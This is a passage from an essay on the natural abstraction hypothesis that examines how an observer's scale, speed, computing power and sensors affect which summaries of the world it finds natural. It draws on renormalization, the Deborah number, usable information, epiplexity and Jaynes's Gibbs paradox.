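*Life at low Reynolds number isn't such a drag* (2024) derives the Reynolds number as a ratio of two distances. The first is how far a body would coast if only the fluid's stickiness slowed it down. The second is how far it would coast if only the effort of pushing fluid aside slowed it down, which is about its own length. A body with a low Reynolds number therefore stops within a tiny fraction of its length. The number is about a million for a person swimming at 1 metre a second and about 0.00003 for Purcell's bacterium.

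The Reynolds number depends on speed, density and viscosity as well as length. Purcell asked his audience to imagine a man in a swimming pool full of molasses who is not allowed to move any part of his body faster than 1 centimetre a minute. This man has about the same Reynolds number as one of his own sperm, and momentum would be no more useful to him than to a bacterium.

Default use clearly fails for momentum. A bacterium that evolved to summarise its own motion would have no reason to store momentum, however intelligent it was. Existence still holds, because momentum predicts the swimmer's position and not the bacterium's, whoever is observing. Learnability also holds, as Purcell's calculation shows. Anyone who knows the four quantities in the Reynolds number can work out which summary suits a body of a given size and speed, without being that size. The best summary depends on scale,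 but observers at different scales can use the same rule to find it.

### Repeated averaging

Physicists use a general method called renormalization to find out how the best description changes with scale. For a magnet, a physicist starts with a grid of atoms, each acting as a tiny magnet, and divides the grid into small blocks. The physicist replaces each block with a single average, shrinks the picture until the blocks are as far apart as the atoms were, and works out what forces between the blocks would produce the same large-scale behaviour. The physicist then repeats the procedure with the blocks in place of the atoms. If each round doubles the scale, it takes about 23 rounds to get from the distance between atoms, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, to a millimetre.

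Each round changes the numbers that describe the forces. Numbers that grow are called relevant, those that shrink towards zero are irrelevant, and those that stay the same are marginal. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019) credits the physicist Kenneth Wilson with the insight that almost all of these numbers are irrelevant, so a handful is enough to describe the system at large scales.

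Lin and colleagues give a simple example, a model of random images. The parameter y₀ controls how far the brightness at each point strays from its average, y₁ controls how much neighbouring points differ, and y₂, y₃ and so on control finer and finer detail. Averaging over blocks of b × b pixels changes the parameters according to the rule

yᵢ → b^(2−2i) yᵢ.

After ten doublings, b is 1024, so y₀ is about a million times larger, y₁ is unchanged, y₂ is about a million times smaller, and y₃ is about a trillion times smaller. Two images that differ only in y₃ look identical from a distance.

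Lin and colleagues argue that renormalization makes sense only after somebody has specified which features are of interest. It seems to provide what the natural abstraction hypothesis needs, a calculation that starts from the microscopic laws and produces a short list of the quantities that matter, but they warn against reading it this way. The temperature of a liquid is almost all one needs to predict whether it will burn a finger, but for a person with no particular interest in large-scale behaviour, "there is nothing natural about an effective field theory approximation", a kind of simplified description that renormalization produces.

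Later work leaves less to the observer. In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (2017), Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel proposed that each block should keep whatever information it has about its distant surroundings, which is close to Wentworth's definition. A buffer surrounds the block, V, and everything beyond the buffer is the environment, E. The best summary of V is the one that gives the most information about E. The thickness of the buffer determines how far from the block something must be to count as distant.

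Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, showed that this does pick out the quantities that physicists call relevant. They looked for the summary H that minimises

I(V; H) − β I(H; E).

The first term is the amount of information the summary keeps about the block, and the second is the amount it gives about the environment. β sets how many bits of storage one bit of information about the environment is worth. When β is small, the best summary is empty. As β rises, the summary gains a new feature at each of a series of thresholds. With a thick buffer, the first feature to appear is the quantity physicists call most relevant.

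Gordon and colleagues checked the result on the Ising model, a grid of atomic magnets that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. They placed the grid on a cylinder and set it to the critical temperature, at which long-range order is about to appear. The magnetisation, the excess of one direction over the other, was the first feature to emerge, and it did so at the predicted threshold.

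In their formula for large systems, the strength of a feature's signal falls off as exp(−2πΔB/C), where B is the thickness of the buffer, C is the circumference of the cylinder, and Δ is a number specific to the feature. For the Ising model, the textbook values of Δ are 1/8 for the magnetisation and 1 for the energy, which depends on how many neighbours agree. Each time the buffer grows by one circumference, the magnetisation's signal roughly halves and the energy's becomes more than 500 times weaker. These are again two patterns with different correlation lengths, but here the laws of the system determine both.

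Gordon and colleagues agree that relevance is "only meaningfully defined relative to the task at hand". But when the task is to predict a distant environment, two observers of the same magnet largely agree on what is relevant. They may use buffers of different thickness and different values of β, and so stop at different points in the list, but with thick buffers both lists start with the magnetisation. Wentworth's hypothesis needs such an ordering. The proof covers systems with short-range forces in a steady state, so it is encouraging for gases and magnets but provides little evidence about trees or cars.

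The point at which a description stops working also depends partly on the observer. Curiel (2020), in *Schematizing the Observer and the Epistemic Content of Theories*, discusses the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of ordinary fluids. He argues that if the physics alone set their limit, the equations would fail below one fixed length. In practice the length varies with the fluid and the conditions. The variation between fluids is a fact about the world, but the length also gets smaller as physicists improve their instruments and their models of how those instruments work.

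### A patchwork of theories

In her 2026 essay, Margot Stakenborg drew a more sceptical conclusion from the way physics changes with scale. She described physics as a patchwork of theories that each work in one regime, such as quantum mechanics for very small things and general relativity for strong gravity. Textbooks often present one theory as a limiting case of another. Stakenborg followed the philosopher Robert Batterman in arguing that these limits are typically singular, meaning behaviour near the limit does not smoothly approach behaviour at the limit.

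One of Batterman's cases is light. One can usually treat light of very short wavelength as rays that travel in straight lines. But where a curved surface focuses the rays, as on the bright curve at the bottom of a sunlit coffee cup, ray theory predicts infinite brightness. Wave theory predicts finite brightness with fine fringes. At the simplest kind of bright curve, halving the wavelength makes the peak about 26% brighter, so it grows without limit as the wavelength shrinks. Batterman holds that explaining the fringes takes ideas from both theories.

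Another of Stakenborg's examples is gravity. To show that Einstein's theory turns into Newton's when gravity is weak and speeds are low, physicists first had to rewrite Newton's theory in geometrical terms that Newton never used. She added that whether the reduction succeeds depends on which quantities the approximation is meant to preserve. She inferred that an AI system trained on data from one scale may not arrive at the concepts suited to another, and that training on data from every scale might produce a patchwork of concepts instead of a unified set.

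This is a good argument against expecting default use across very different scales, because an observer who knew only ray theory would not reach wave theory by adjusting it slightly. It is weaker against learnability, because every real wavelength is greater than zero. At any such wavelength, wave theory gives a finite answer everywhere, agrees with ray theory away from the bright curves, and shows where ray theory breaks down. An observer who has wave theory can therefore understand why others use rays. Batterman may still be right that a good explanation needs both theories, but his claim is about what makes an explanation satisfying, and this observer can predict the fringes whether or not he is right.

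The strongest physical evidence on the other side is universality: many systems that differ microscopically behave identically at large scales. As water under high pressure approaches its critical temperature, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks in proportion to the remaining temperature gap raised to the power of about 0.33. Carbon dioxide and certain magnets have different critical temperatures but the same power, with magnetisation taking the place of the density difference in magnets. Renormalization explains the match by showing that, near the critical point, these systems differ only in irrelevant quantities, which the averaging removes.

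Stakenborg replied that universality depends on choices too. A physicist has to decide how to group atoms into blocks and which details to average away, and different decisions can give different results. She argued that universality holds across materials with different microscopic details, but not across arbitrary ways of averaging those details.

She is right about the calculation, but the power of 0.33 does not depend on it. Experimenters can measure densities and temperatures without grouping atoms into blocks, and an averaging method that gave a different power would be wrong about water. An observer still has to choose whether to look at large-scale behaviour, and one the size of a molecule would have little reason to. Critical points are also special conditions that most everyday objects are nowhere near.

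Universality makes large observers agree by removing the information that distinguishes one microscopic system from another, so it also limits what they can learn. Somebody who knew only the power of 0.33 could not tell whether it came from water, carbon dioxide or a magnet, let alone work out what molecules are like. People eventually learned about molecules partly by looking through microscopes at grains less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, which are large enough to see but small enough to jitter when water molecules hit them unevenly.

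## Time, speed and computing power

Observers differ in speed as well as size. A "faster" observer may sample the world at shorter intervals, as a high-speed camera does. It may care about shorter horizons, as a goalkeeper does compared with a farmer. Or it may compute more per second. The sampling interval and the horizon determine which variables the observer measures and which later ones it tries to predict, so they can change which latents are natural. Computing speed doesn't change the probabilities, but it affects which regularities the observer can find and which it can use in the time available.

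### A particle in two wells

Suppose a particle sits in one of two wells, left or right, and each well has two positions, front and back. At every step the particle switches wells with probability 0.001 and, independently, switches between front and back with probability 0.3. This is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Let X₁ be the particle's state now, with all four states equally likely, and X₂ its state n steps later. The candidate natural latent is the well the particle is in now.

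If something flips between two values with probability p per step, the chance that it has the opposite value after n steps is

(1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2.

This gives the following figures for the two conditions on a natural latent, mediation and redundancy:

| Steps | Chance that the well differs | Chance that the position differs | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
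| 1 | 0.1% | 30% | 0.119 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.99% | 49.995% | 0.000000008 | 0.080 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 50% | almost 0 | 0.44 |
| 5000 | 49.998% | 50% | almost 0 | almost 1 |

After one step, the well fails to mediate between the two states, because somebody who knows the well can still use the particle's present position to guess the next one, and will be right 70% of the time instead of 50%. After ten steps, the present position no longer helps somebody who knows the well predict the later one, but the later state still reveals the original well with little doubt, so the well is a good natural latent. After 5000 steps, the two states share only about a billionth of a bit, so the later state reveals almost nothing about where the particle started, and the natural latent is empty.

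The change is gradual. The two errors add up to 0.13 bits after one step, fall to their lowest total of about 0.03 after three, and reach 0.08 after ten. An observer who records only which well the particle is in gives up a forecast it could have made at one step. It gives up nothing at ten steps, when its remaining doubt comes from the small chance that the particle has changed wells.

*Natural Latents* calls the general case timescale separation. If a chain runs for T steps and its state then splits into a component that has almost certainly stayed the same and a component that no longer depends on its starting value, the first component should be an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last. In the two-well chain, the correlation between earlier and later positions falls to 37% in about one step, while the correlation between earlier and later wells takes about 500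 steps to fall that far. This gap leaves room for a suitable T. If the particle changed wells with probability 0.2 per step, there would be almost no gap, and the well would not be a good natural latent for any T.

Chemists also have to choose a timescale when they simulate molecules, which stay close to one shape for a long time before they switch to another. Wang and Tiwary (2020), in *State Predictive Information Bottleneck*, trained a neural network to predict which long-lived state a molecule will be in after a chosen delay. They interpret the delay as the time resolution that the researcher cares about. Given a delay, the method finds the states by itself. A longer delay generally produces fewer states, according to *Graph Neural Network-State Predictive Information Bottleneck (GNN-SPIB) approach for learning molecular thermodynamics* (2024). *Single Molecule Data Analysis* (2016) describes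 a similar pattern in models built from measured time series, where longer timescales give simpler networks of states. The states depend on the delay the researcher chooses and otherwise on how the molecule behaves, as one would expect if natural abstractions exist relative to a time horizon.

A short sampling interval has a different effect from a short horizon. An observer who looks at the particle only every tenth step sees each position as an independent coin toss and cannot discover that it depends on earlier positions. An observer who looks at every step can discard nine out of ten readings and have exactly the slower observer's data. The faster observer may also identify the well more accurately by using all the readings. If a sensor misreads the well 20% of the time, the majority of nine successive readings is wrong only about 2% of the time, and the particle rarely changes wells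 in nine steps.

Frequent readings can also reveal variables that no single reading contains. *Maximally predictive states* (2021) describes a method that received only the position of a particle in a double well, at short intervals, and recovered the particle's momentum by combining successive readings. The paper also extracts coarse states from partial readings of a chaotic system, so an observer who samples quickly can still find slow variables.

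### The Deborah number

Whether a material counts as a solid or a liquid depends on time in the same way. Marcus Reiner, in *The Deborah Number*, proposed a measure of this:

D = relaxation time / observation time.

The relaxation time is roughly how long a material takes to give way after something deforms it. A material behaves as a solid when its Deborah number is high and flows when it is low. In August 1963, Reiner gave the talk at a congress on the science of flow, according to Physics Today's *The Deborah number* (2011). He took the name from the biblical prophetess Deborah, who sang that the mountains flowed before the Lord. He explained that people do not see mountains flow because they do not live long enough.

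A ball of putty with a relaxation time of one second bounces when it hits the floor, because the impact lasts perhaps 5 milliseconds, which makes D 200. If the same ball sits on a table for an hour, D is about 0.0003 and the ball slumps into a puddle. Liquid water relaxes in about a trillionth of a second, so it behaves as a liquid over any interval a person could notice.

The two-well chain also has Deborah numbers (D), if the relaxation time is defined as the time a correlation takes to fall to 37%. At a horizon of ten steps, D is about 50 for the well and 0.1 for the position, so the well behaves as if it were fixed and the position as if it were fluid. At 5000 steps, D for the well is also 0.1. An observer should remember quantities with a high D and can forget those with a low D. Quantities with a D near 1, such as the position at a horizon of one step, are awkward because they are not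 reliable enough to be redundant but cannot be forgotten either.

A climber who swings an axe into a glacier and a scientist who surveys it every summer will use different abstractions for the same ice, but each can use the ice's relaxation time to calculate what the other will find. The observation time also does not have to match the observer's own pace or lifespan. Reiner advised the designer of a concrete bridge to compare the relaxation time of concrete with the bridge's intended service life, and an engineer can do this even if the bridge will outlast everyone who worked on it.

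### Fast thinkers and long averages

An AI system could be much faster than a bridge designer. In *Slow Motion Videos as AI Risk Intuition Pumps*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch starts from the claim that transistors can switch about ten million times as fast as brain cells fire. He shows people a slow-motion film of passengers on a railway platform and asks them to imagine AI systems running the world that much faster than humans do. People would look nearly stationary to them, like plants or rocks.

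Some readers thought a factor of ten million was far too high, since one step of reasoning in a large AI system takes a great many transistor operations, and one suggested that a factor of a hundred was more plausible. At a factor of a thousand, one second would give the AI system as much thinking time as a person gets in 17 minutes, and one day as much as a person gets in nearly three years. A person does not process much information in 17 minutes. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) cites a survey by Zheng and Meister in which people doing very different tasks all handled about 10 bits of relevant information per second.

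It does not follow that the AI system would be confined to short intervals. People are slow, but they study chemical reactions that finish in a trillionth of a second and continents that drift a few centimetres a year. Averaging over a long period doesn't even take much memory. An observer can store a single number and adjust it after every reading:

new average = old average + (reading − old average) / N.

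If N is the number of readings in a year, the result reflects roughly the last year, whether the readings come once a day or a million times a second. But thinking faster does not make slow data arrive sooner, so an AI system has to wait a year to learn next year's rainfall, just as people do. Until then, it can only analyze the records people already have more thoroughly.

Speed could still shorten an AI system's horizon by accident. Designers often train a system to value a reward slightly less for each step it has to wait. With a reduction of 1% per step, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one. If each step lasts a second, the system looks ahead for a minute or two. If designers shorten the steps to a millisecond and change nothing else, it looks ahead for about a tenth of a second, and different variables become worth tracking. They can restore the old horizon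 by cutting the reduction to about 0.001% per step. The system's speed of thought would affect its abstractions only by changing its horizon.

Critch's readers also pointed out that running a machine's software faster does not let the machine move a thousand times faster. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a drone flying a hundred times as fast needs at least ten thousand times the energy. An AI system that depends on factories, vehicles and people therefore has a reason to track what they will do over hours and years. Another reader objected that the film leads viewers to picture a mind with human concepts running at high speed. The objection is fair, because a difference in speed is not evidence about whether the concepts are the same.

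### Information that only some observers can use

Computing power matters most when a pattern is present in the data but takes a lot of computation to find. Standard measures of information ignore how much computation is needed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an army that intercepts its opponent's encrypted messages. By the standard measures, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. The army's analysts lack that power, so the messages are noise to them.

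Xu and colleagues define a measure that depends on the observer. Let V be the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. H_V(Y | X) is the smallest average uncertainty about Y, in bits, that any rule in V can achieve from the data X, and H_V(Y) is the same quantity without the data. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this equals the standard measure. If V contains only the rules a person uses to read ordinary text, the encrypted messages give almost no usable information about the plans, and decrypting them creates plenty without adding any data.

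By the standard measure of information, processing a message can never add information about its source. The Telephone Theorem depends on this rule because its first step is that no player in the line can add information that the previous player lacked. This step fails for usable information. If one player receives a coded message and passes on the decoded version, the next player can use more of it than the previous one could. The facts that remain at a distance may therefore be the same for every observer in principle, while observers with different amounts of computing power can read different parts of them.

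The difference in available computation has to be very large to matter for a well-encrypted message. Suppose the key has 128 bits, and the only way to find it is to try all 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. An observer who tries 10¹⁸ keys a second needs about eleven trillion years to try them all, and one who is a thousand times faster still needs about eleven billion. A thousandfold increase in speed offsets about ten bits of key length, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

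*Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since it began, fewer than the possible values of a 400-bit key. Some patterns are therefore out of reach of brute force for any observer. A cleverer method might still find them, and nobody has proved that today's codes are safe from such a method. An observer who discovered one would find structure in data that looks like noise to others, even without a faster computer.

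### Structure and noise at different budgets

Usable information measures how well an observer can predict, but not how much the observer has to learn in order to do so. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the two. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and pick the one that minimises

length of P + average number of bits needed to encode X using P.

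The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, which is the amount of structure that an observer with time limit T can extract. The remaining bits are random to this observer. Changing T can change how much of the data counts as structure and how much as randomness.

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small random seed, of 128 bits for example, into a string of perhaps a million bits. By the standard measure, the string contains only 128 bits of information. But Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer with a realistic time limit finds almost a million bits of randomness in it and practically no structure. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

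They also tested neural networks on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value based only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The networks were given a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15 they soon predicted it perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30 they made no progress, although that rule is just as short and involves no chance. Under rule 54 they improved slowly and learned a lot.

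Patterns of the kind that rule 54 produces are easier to picture in the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton. One small shape, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If a glider is alone on a board of 2000 by 2000 cells, updating every cell for 4000 steps takes 16 billion operations. An observer who knows about gliders can divide 4000 by 4 and conclude that it will have moved 1000 cells. An observer with plenty of computing power can predict everything from the rules of the game, which do not mention gliders, but a weaker one needs more concepts to make up for its lack of power.

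Finzi and colleagues observed something like this switch under rule 54. They compared a network that predicted the final row directly with one that could work through the intermediate rows. At low budgets the direct network did better, and it learned more structure as its budget grew, which they attribute to it recognising more kinds of moving pattern. Beyond a certain budget, the network that worked through the rows suddenly did better, and the measured structure dropped sharply, probably because this network had learned to apply the rule repeatedly. The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from the change in program length, but it fits the theory well.

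This result is awkward for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The two networks had the same data, sensors, goal and horizon, but the one with more computing power apparently stopped using the higher-level concepts because it no longer needed them.

### Whether natural abstractions are the cheap ones

Wentworth accepts that a mind could model the world without natural abstractions, but argues that it would need far more computation, data or both, perhaps exponentially more. For example, it might have to simulate everything at the quantum level. He therefore expects nearly all highly capable systems to use natural abstractions in practice.

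Simulating everything at the quantum level would take a huge amount of memory on an ordinary computer. A general description of n quantum particles that can each be in two states takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles this is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, and *Computational capacity of the universe* puts the number of bits available in all matter at about 10⁹⁰.

Learning without abstractions is equally demanding. If an observer with 100 on-off sensors treated every combination of readings as a separate case, it would have about 10³⁰ cases to learn. With a thousand times as much data, it could handle only ten more sensors.

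Finzi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about natural data. A much simpler program, such as a simulation of the basic laws of physics, might in principle replace everything a network learns from pictures and text, but they expect no physically possible observer to be able to run it. Within realistic computing budgets, they expect more computing power to reveal more structure. For a fixed set of data, however, their estimates approach a limit as the computing budget grows, so an AI system with vast computing power and only human records to learn from might soon run out of new structure to find. The researchers extrapolated these estimates from existing neural networks, so a better learning method could have a different limit. Epiplexity also measures only how much structure an observer has learned, so two observers with the same score may have learned different things.

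Whether an observer with far more data and computing power would keep a detail that others discard depends on why they discard it. In a gas, the detail is not available. If errors grow tenfold with every collision, a forecast over a thousand collisions needs about a thousand correct decimal places at the start. For a molecule of air in a ten-centimetre flask, quantum mechanics allows about ten decimal places along each direction, shared between position and velocity. Faster computing cannot supply the rest, so even an extremely powerful observer will forecast the gas from its energy, volume and number of molecules. With the glider, by contrast, every cell of the board is visible, and people use the concept only because it saves work.

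Many everyday concepts probably lie between these cases. Weather forecasters in the early twentieth century reasoned about fronts, the boundaries between masses of warm and cold air. Modern physical models divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate the wind, pressure and temperature in each one, with no variable for a front. More computing power made the concept unnecessary for the calculation, but the models still use summaries, such as the temperature of a box, rather than tracking individual molecules. Halving the width of the boxes in every direction, and the time step with it, takes about 16 times as much computation, so a computer a thousand times faster allows boxes only about six times narrower. Shrinking the boxes from 10 kilometres wide to the spacing between air molecules would take roughly 10⁵⁰ times as much computation.

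Wentworth's argument is therefore very convincing for temperature, where the alternative requires an infeasible amount of computation, and less so for fronts, where an ordinary increase in computing power was enough. The kind of computer an observer has also matters. A quantum computer could represent those 300 particles with 300 of its basic units, so a description that is infeasible for one observer may be manageable for another. The computation required gives observers a strong reason to avoid modelling the world particle by particle, but it does not guarantee that they will all choose the same higher level of description.

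A more powerful observer can learn a less powerful observer's concepts more easily than the reverse. Fronts still appear in the output of a weather model, and anybody who can run the model can look for them. A less powerful observer may never discover the structure in an encrypted message, but it can sometimes use another observer's discovery. Once somebody has found the 128-bit key, the army's analysts need only the key and an ordinary computer to read the whole message.

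## Sensors and data

An observer can find a pattern only if its sensors pick up something that depends on that pattern. An army that had never intercepted its enemy's messages could not read them with any amount of computing power. Soto and Wentworth discussed this limit in their 2024 conversation, using a gas as their example.

### The position of one molecule

Soto began by suggesting that pressure is a useful summary only for somebody interested in the large-scale behaviour of a gas, not for somebody who wants to know the exact position of one molecule.

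Wentworth replied that pressure, volume and temperature would be the right summary even then. Together they contain practically all the information that an observer's measurements provide about the gas's later state, including the molecule's position, so no other summary of the same measurements would predict that position better. The prediction may still be very poor, and for a fine enough detail, such as the tenth binary digit of the position, it is no better than a guess. Wentworth accepted that an observer interested only in that detail would need no summary at all.

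Soto was not convinced, because microstates with the same pressure can have the molecule anywhere in the flask, and those with the molecule in the same place can have any pressure. Knowing one therefore doesn't help an observer who needs the other. Wentworth answered that observers don't choose which macrostates they track. Their instruments can tell only some microstates apart, and they can choose only how much of the readings to discard. Because the motion is chaotic, only extremely precise readings would improve a forecast of where one molecule will be much later.

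Whether Wentworth is right depends on how far ahead the observer forecasts. Collisions scramble a molecule's path, but they also stop it from getting far. In still air at room temperature, a molecule typically drifts about 6 millimetres in any one direction in a second, and about 5 centimetres in a minute. An observer who could tag one molecule in a ten-centimetre flask and locate it to within a centimetre could forecast its position fairly well for several seconds, but would have almost no idea where it was after five minutes. Wentworth is therefore right about long forecasts whatever the observer's instruments, within reason, but is right about forecasts of a few seconds only for observers who cannot tell one molecule from another.

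Soto then restated the position in terms of sensors. An observer's senses determine which distinctions it can make. Its natural abstractions are the summaries that keep nearly all the useful information in those distinctions, so these abstractions may change with its senses. An agent cannot pursue a goal that depends on a distinction it cannot make, although evolution should rarely produce agents with such goals.

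Wentworth agreed with all of this, but denied that the set of abstractions is fixed, since a general intelligence can pick up new ones when it needs them. Soto gave the example of infrared light, which people cannot see, though they can build a thermal camera and use its pictures almost as easily as if they had infrared eyes. Two agents who keep extending their senses in this way should end up able to make much the same distinctions. Soto found this reasonable but wanted a more quantitative argument, and noted that it assumes some simple structure, such as the laws of physics, connects what an agent can observe to what it cannot.

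### Two kinds of argon

Physicists met the same problem in the nineteenth century, when they tried to calculate how entropy changes as gases mix. The entropy of a macrostate measures how many microstates belong to it. Mixing two different gases raises the entropy by an amount that does not depend on how different they are, but mixing two samples of the same gas does not raise it.

Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, traced the explanation to work that the physicist J. Willard Gibbs did in the 1870s, and illustrated it with an invented case. Suppose that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2. They are identical except that A2 can pass through a rare material called Whifnium and A1 cannot, and nobody has discovered Whifnium yet. If a fraction f of the argon is A1, and the two kinds start in separate halves of a container sized to give them equal pressure, the entropy of mixing is

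ΔS = −nR [f ln f + (1 − f) ln(1 − f)],

where n is the total number of moles and R is the gas constant, about 8.3 joules per mole per degree. For half a mole of each kind, this is about 5.8 joules per degree.

A physicist today would put the entropy of mixing at zero, because nobody can tell the two kinds apart. That answer correctly predicts every measurement anyone can make without Whifnium. A physicist of the next century, who has Whifnium, would put it at 5.8 and would also be right. The difference has practical consequences, because the later physicist can get work out of the mixing:

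W = TΔS.

At room temperature this comes to about 1700 joules, enough to lift a 10-kilogram weight by more than 17 metres. A piston made of Whifnium delivers half of it. A2 passes through the piston, while A1 expands and pushes it, drawing heat from the surroundings. A piston made of a second material, which lets through A1 but not A2, delivers the other half.

If the gases simply mix, every atom may follow the same path whichever physicist is watching. Jaynes concluded that neither physicist is wrong, because they place the same microstate in different classes. Energy, by contrast, belongs to the microstate itself, so they have to agree about it. To readers who worried that this made entropy subjective, Jaynes replied that the number of fish a person catches is an objective fact, yet depends on what that person knows about fish. Physics students and teachers still struggle with the paradox,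 and McGlynn (2025) recommends Jaynes's treatment to them.

The example supports Soto's restatement, but it also fits Wentworth's view better than it may seem to. The later physicist keeps pressure, volume and temperature and adds one more variable, the proportion of A1. The earlier physicist can also discover that something is missing. Someone who watches the Whifnium piston without knowing about the two kinds sees heat turn entirely into work with no other change, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Jaynes advised such an observer to look for an overlooked variable before announcing that the law has failed. He did not think the search would ever end, since A2 might itself consist of two kinds that only some further material can separate.

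### Macrostates that predict their own future

In Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, the same question gets a more general treatment.

 They rejected the view that entropy is purely a matter of what somebody knows, since an ice cube would then melt whenever an observer became ignorant enough about it. Their own account gives the observer and the world separate roles:

1. The observer's instruments sort microstates into classes, one for each possible reading.
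2. The observer records a series of readings, and treats two past series as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for all future readings.
3. Each group of equivalent series becomes one macrostate.

These macrostates form a Markov chain, so an observer who knows the present one can't improve its predictions by also knowing earlier ones. Shalizi and Moore cite a proof that no coarser grouping predicts as well, and that this grouping is essentially unique. The first step depends on the observer, but after that the physics of the system determines the result.

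Sometimes the observer ends up with the same variables they began with, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas near equilibrium. In other cases the observer has to add something. An iron bar's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields it has been in before, so an observer who measures only the present field must also remember the earlier ones. An observer who also measures the bar's magnetisation doesn't need to remember them.

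The procedure can also remove distinctions. Some liquid crystals consist of rod-shaped molecules that are the same either way round. If an instrument recorded which end of each rod was the front, that part of the reading would be random, and the procedure would discard it. In an extreme case, the procedure discards everything. If somebody measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas at a fixed temperature once a year, the small fluctuations in one reading don't help predict the next, so nothing is left.

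Shalizi and Moore also calculated how much of a description of a gas helps predict its later state. In a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, the total energy fluctuates slightly, and recording it takes about 33 bits. About 29 of these, or 87%, are informative about the energy a millisecond later. Recording the full microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them are informative about the microstate a nanosecond later. After a millisecond, the proportion would be practically zero.

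Two observers with different instruments may still disagree. Shalizi and Moore expected different starting variables to generally lead to different macrostates, and wrote that "Nature has no preferred questions". They also admitted that they could not explain why temperature is a good variable for almost every kind of system. The natural abstraction hypothesis needs an explanation of this kind, because it predicts that observers who start with different sensors will often arrive at the same variables.

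Temperature may be a natural abstraction partly because objects in contact exchange energy until their temperatures match. Almost anything that changes when it warms up can therefore serve as a thermometer, including a column of mercury, the electrical resistance of a wire and the colour of hot iron. Observers with very different senses would each have some way to detect temperature. The proportion of A1 in a bottle of argon is harder to detect, because only two rare materials respond to it.

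### Whether any coarse-graining would do

Stakenborg drew a more sceptical lesson from the physics of gases. Coarse-graining groups exact states (microstates) into classes (macrostates). To count the microstates in a macrostate, a physicist must divide a continuous range of positions and velocities into small cells, and classical physics does not specify the cells. Different divisions can give different macrostates, so she concluded that nobody can derive the macroscopic variables from the microscopic physics alone.

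The size of the cells turns out not to matter much. Halving the volume of every cell doubles the count for every macrostate, which adds the same constant to every entropy. Heat and work depend only on differences in entropy, so the constant cancels out. Her argument has more force when it concerns which states belong together, but even there the choice is not free. The particle in two wells shows why. It has four possible states, left or right and front or back, and there are three ways to sort four states into two pairs:

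| How the observer pairs the states | Chance of finding the particle in the same pair ten steps later |
|---|---|
| By well (left or right) | 99% |
| By position (front or back) | 50.005% |
| By diagonal (left-front with right-back, left-back with right-front) | 50.005% |

An observer may use any of these pairings, but only the first is useful for predicting itself ten steps ahead. Similarly, Jaynes held that experimenters can choose whatever macroscopic variables they like, but that thermodynamics works only for a set whose members have reproducible connections with each other. Predictability alone is not enough. Shalizi and Moore noted that somebody who put every microstate into one class could correctly predict that the system would stay in that class, but would learn nothing.

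Coarse-graining is therefore not unique, but most coarse-grainings are useless for prediction. The same particle also illustrates a problem for default use. Suppose an observer's only instrument reports which diagonal the particle is on. The reading changes with probability 0.3004 at every step, regardless of what happened earlier, so a record of any length gives no information about which well the particle is in. Shalizi and Moore's procedure stops immediately, because the diagonal readings already form a Markov chain. Even an observer with unlimited intelligence would not find the one variable that makes long forecasts possible, and would have no reason from its readings to look for it.

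### What instruments can add

An observer with just one instrument is a contrived case, because real agents have many. A variable that none of these instruments measures directly often still affects one of them. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel spread sunlight into a spectrum with a prism and found that a thermometer placed just beyond the red end warmed up. It was warmed by infrared light, which he could not see.

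Physicists found the neutrino by following the kind of advice Jaynes gave. Electrons emitted by certain radioactive atoms had a range of energies, but conservation of energy seemed to require a single value. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle carried off the missing energy, and in 1956 experimenters detected it. The two kinds of argon would be much harder to discover, because without Whifnium they cause no noticeable discrepancy.

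Stakenborg questioned whether instruments free people from their own point of view. A camera records the band of light that human eyes can see, and a microphone records the range of human hearing. When physicists looked for the Higgs boson with the Large Hadron Collider, they used their existing theory to choose the energies. A civilisation with other senses and other theories might build different instruments and collect different data.

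She is right about cameras, whose main purpose is to make pictures for people. Radio telescopes and X-ray machines are better examples for Wentworth, since they respond to things that no human sense detects. Her objection is therefore strongest for an AI system that learns only from stored photographs and text. Reasoning cannot add an infrared reading to a photograph that lacks one, but an agent that can run its own experiments can take the reading.

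A reader of the Soto–Wentworth conversation also objected that a gas is a misleading example because it has essentially one useful set of summaries, with nothing between them and the molecules. In the reader's view, a more typical scene has a huge number of equally valid abstractions at many levels of detail, and an agent with limited resources will learn only a few of them. Two agents that could build any instrument might still build different ones. This is a good reason to doubt default use for specialised abstractions, but a weaker one for something like temperature, which is useful in almost any investigation.

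### Knowing that a latent exists

Observers can also share a latent when only one of them can measure it. Wentworth's example is the typical DNA sequence of a species of tree. Long before anyone could read DNA, biologists could infer that something like it existed, because trees of one species resemble each other and can interbreed, so something must carry the information that makes them alike. Biologists later identified DNA as the carrier, and much later read the sequences.

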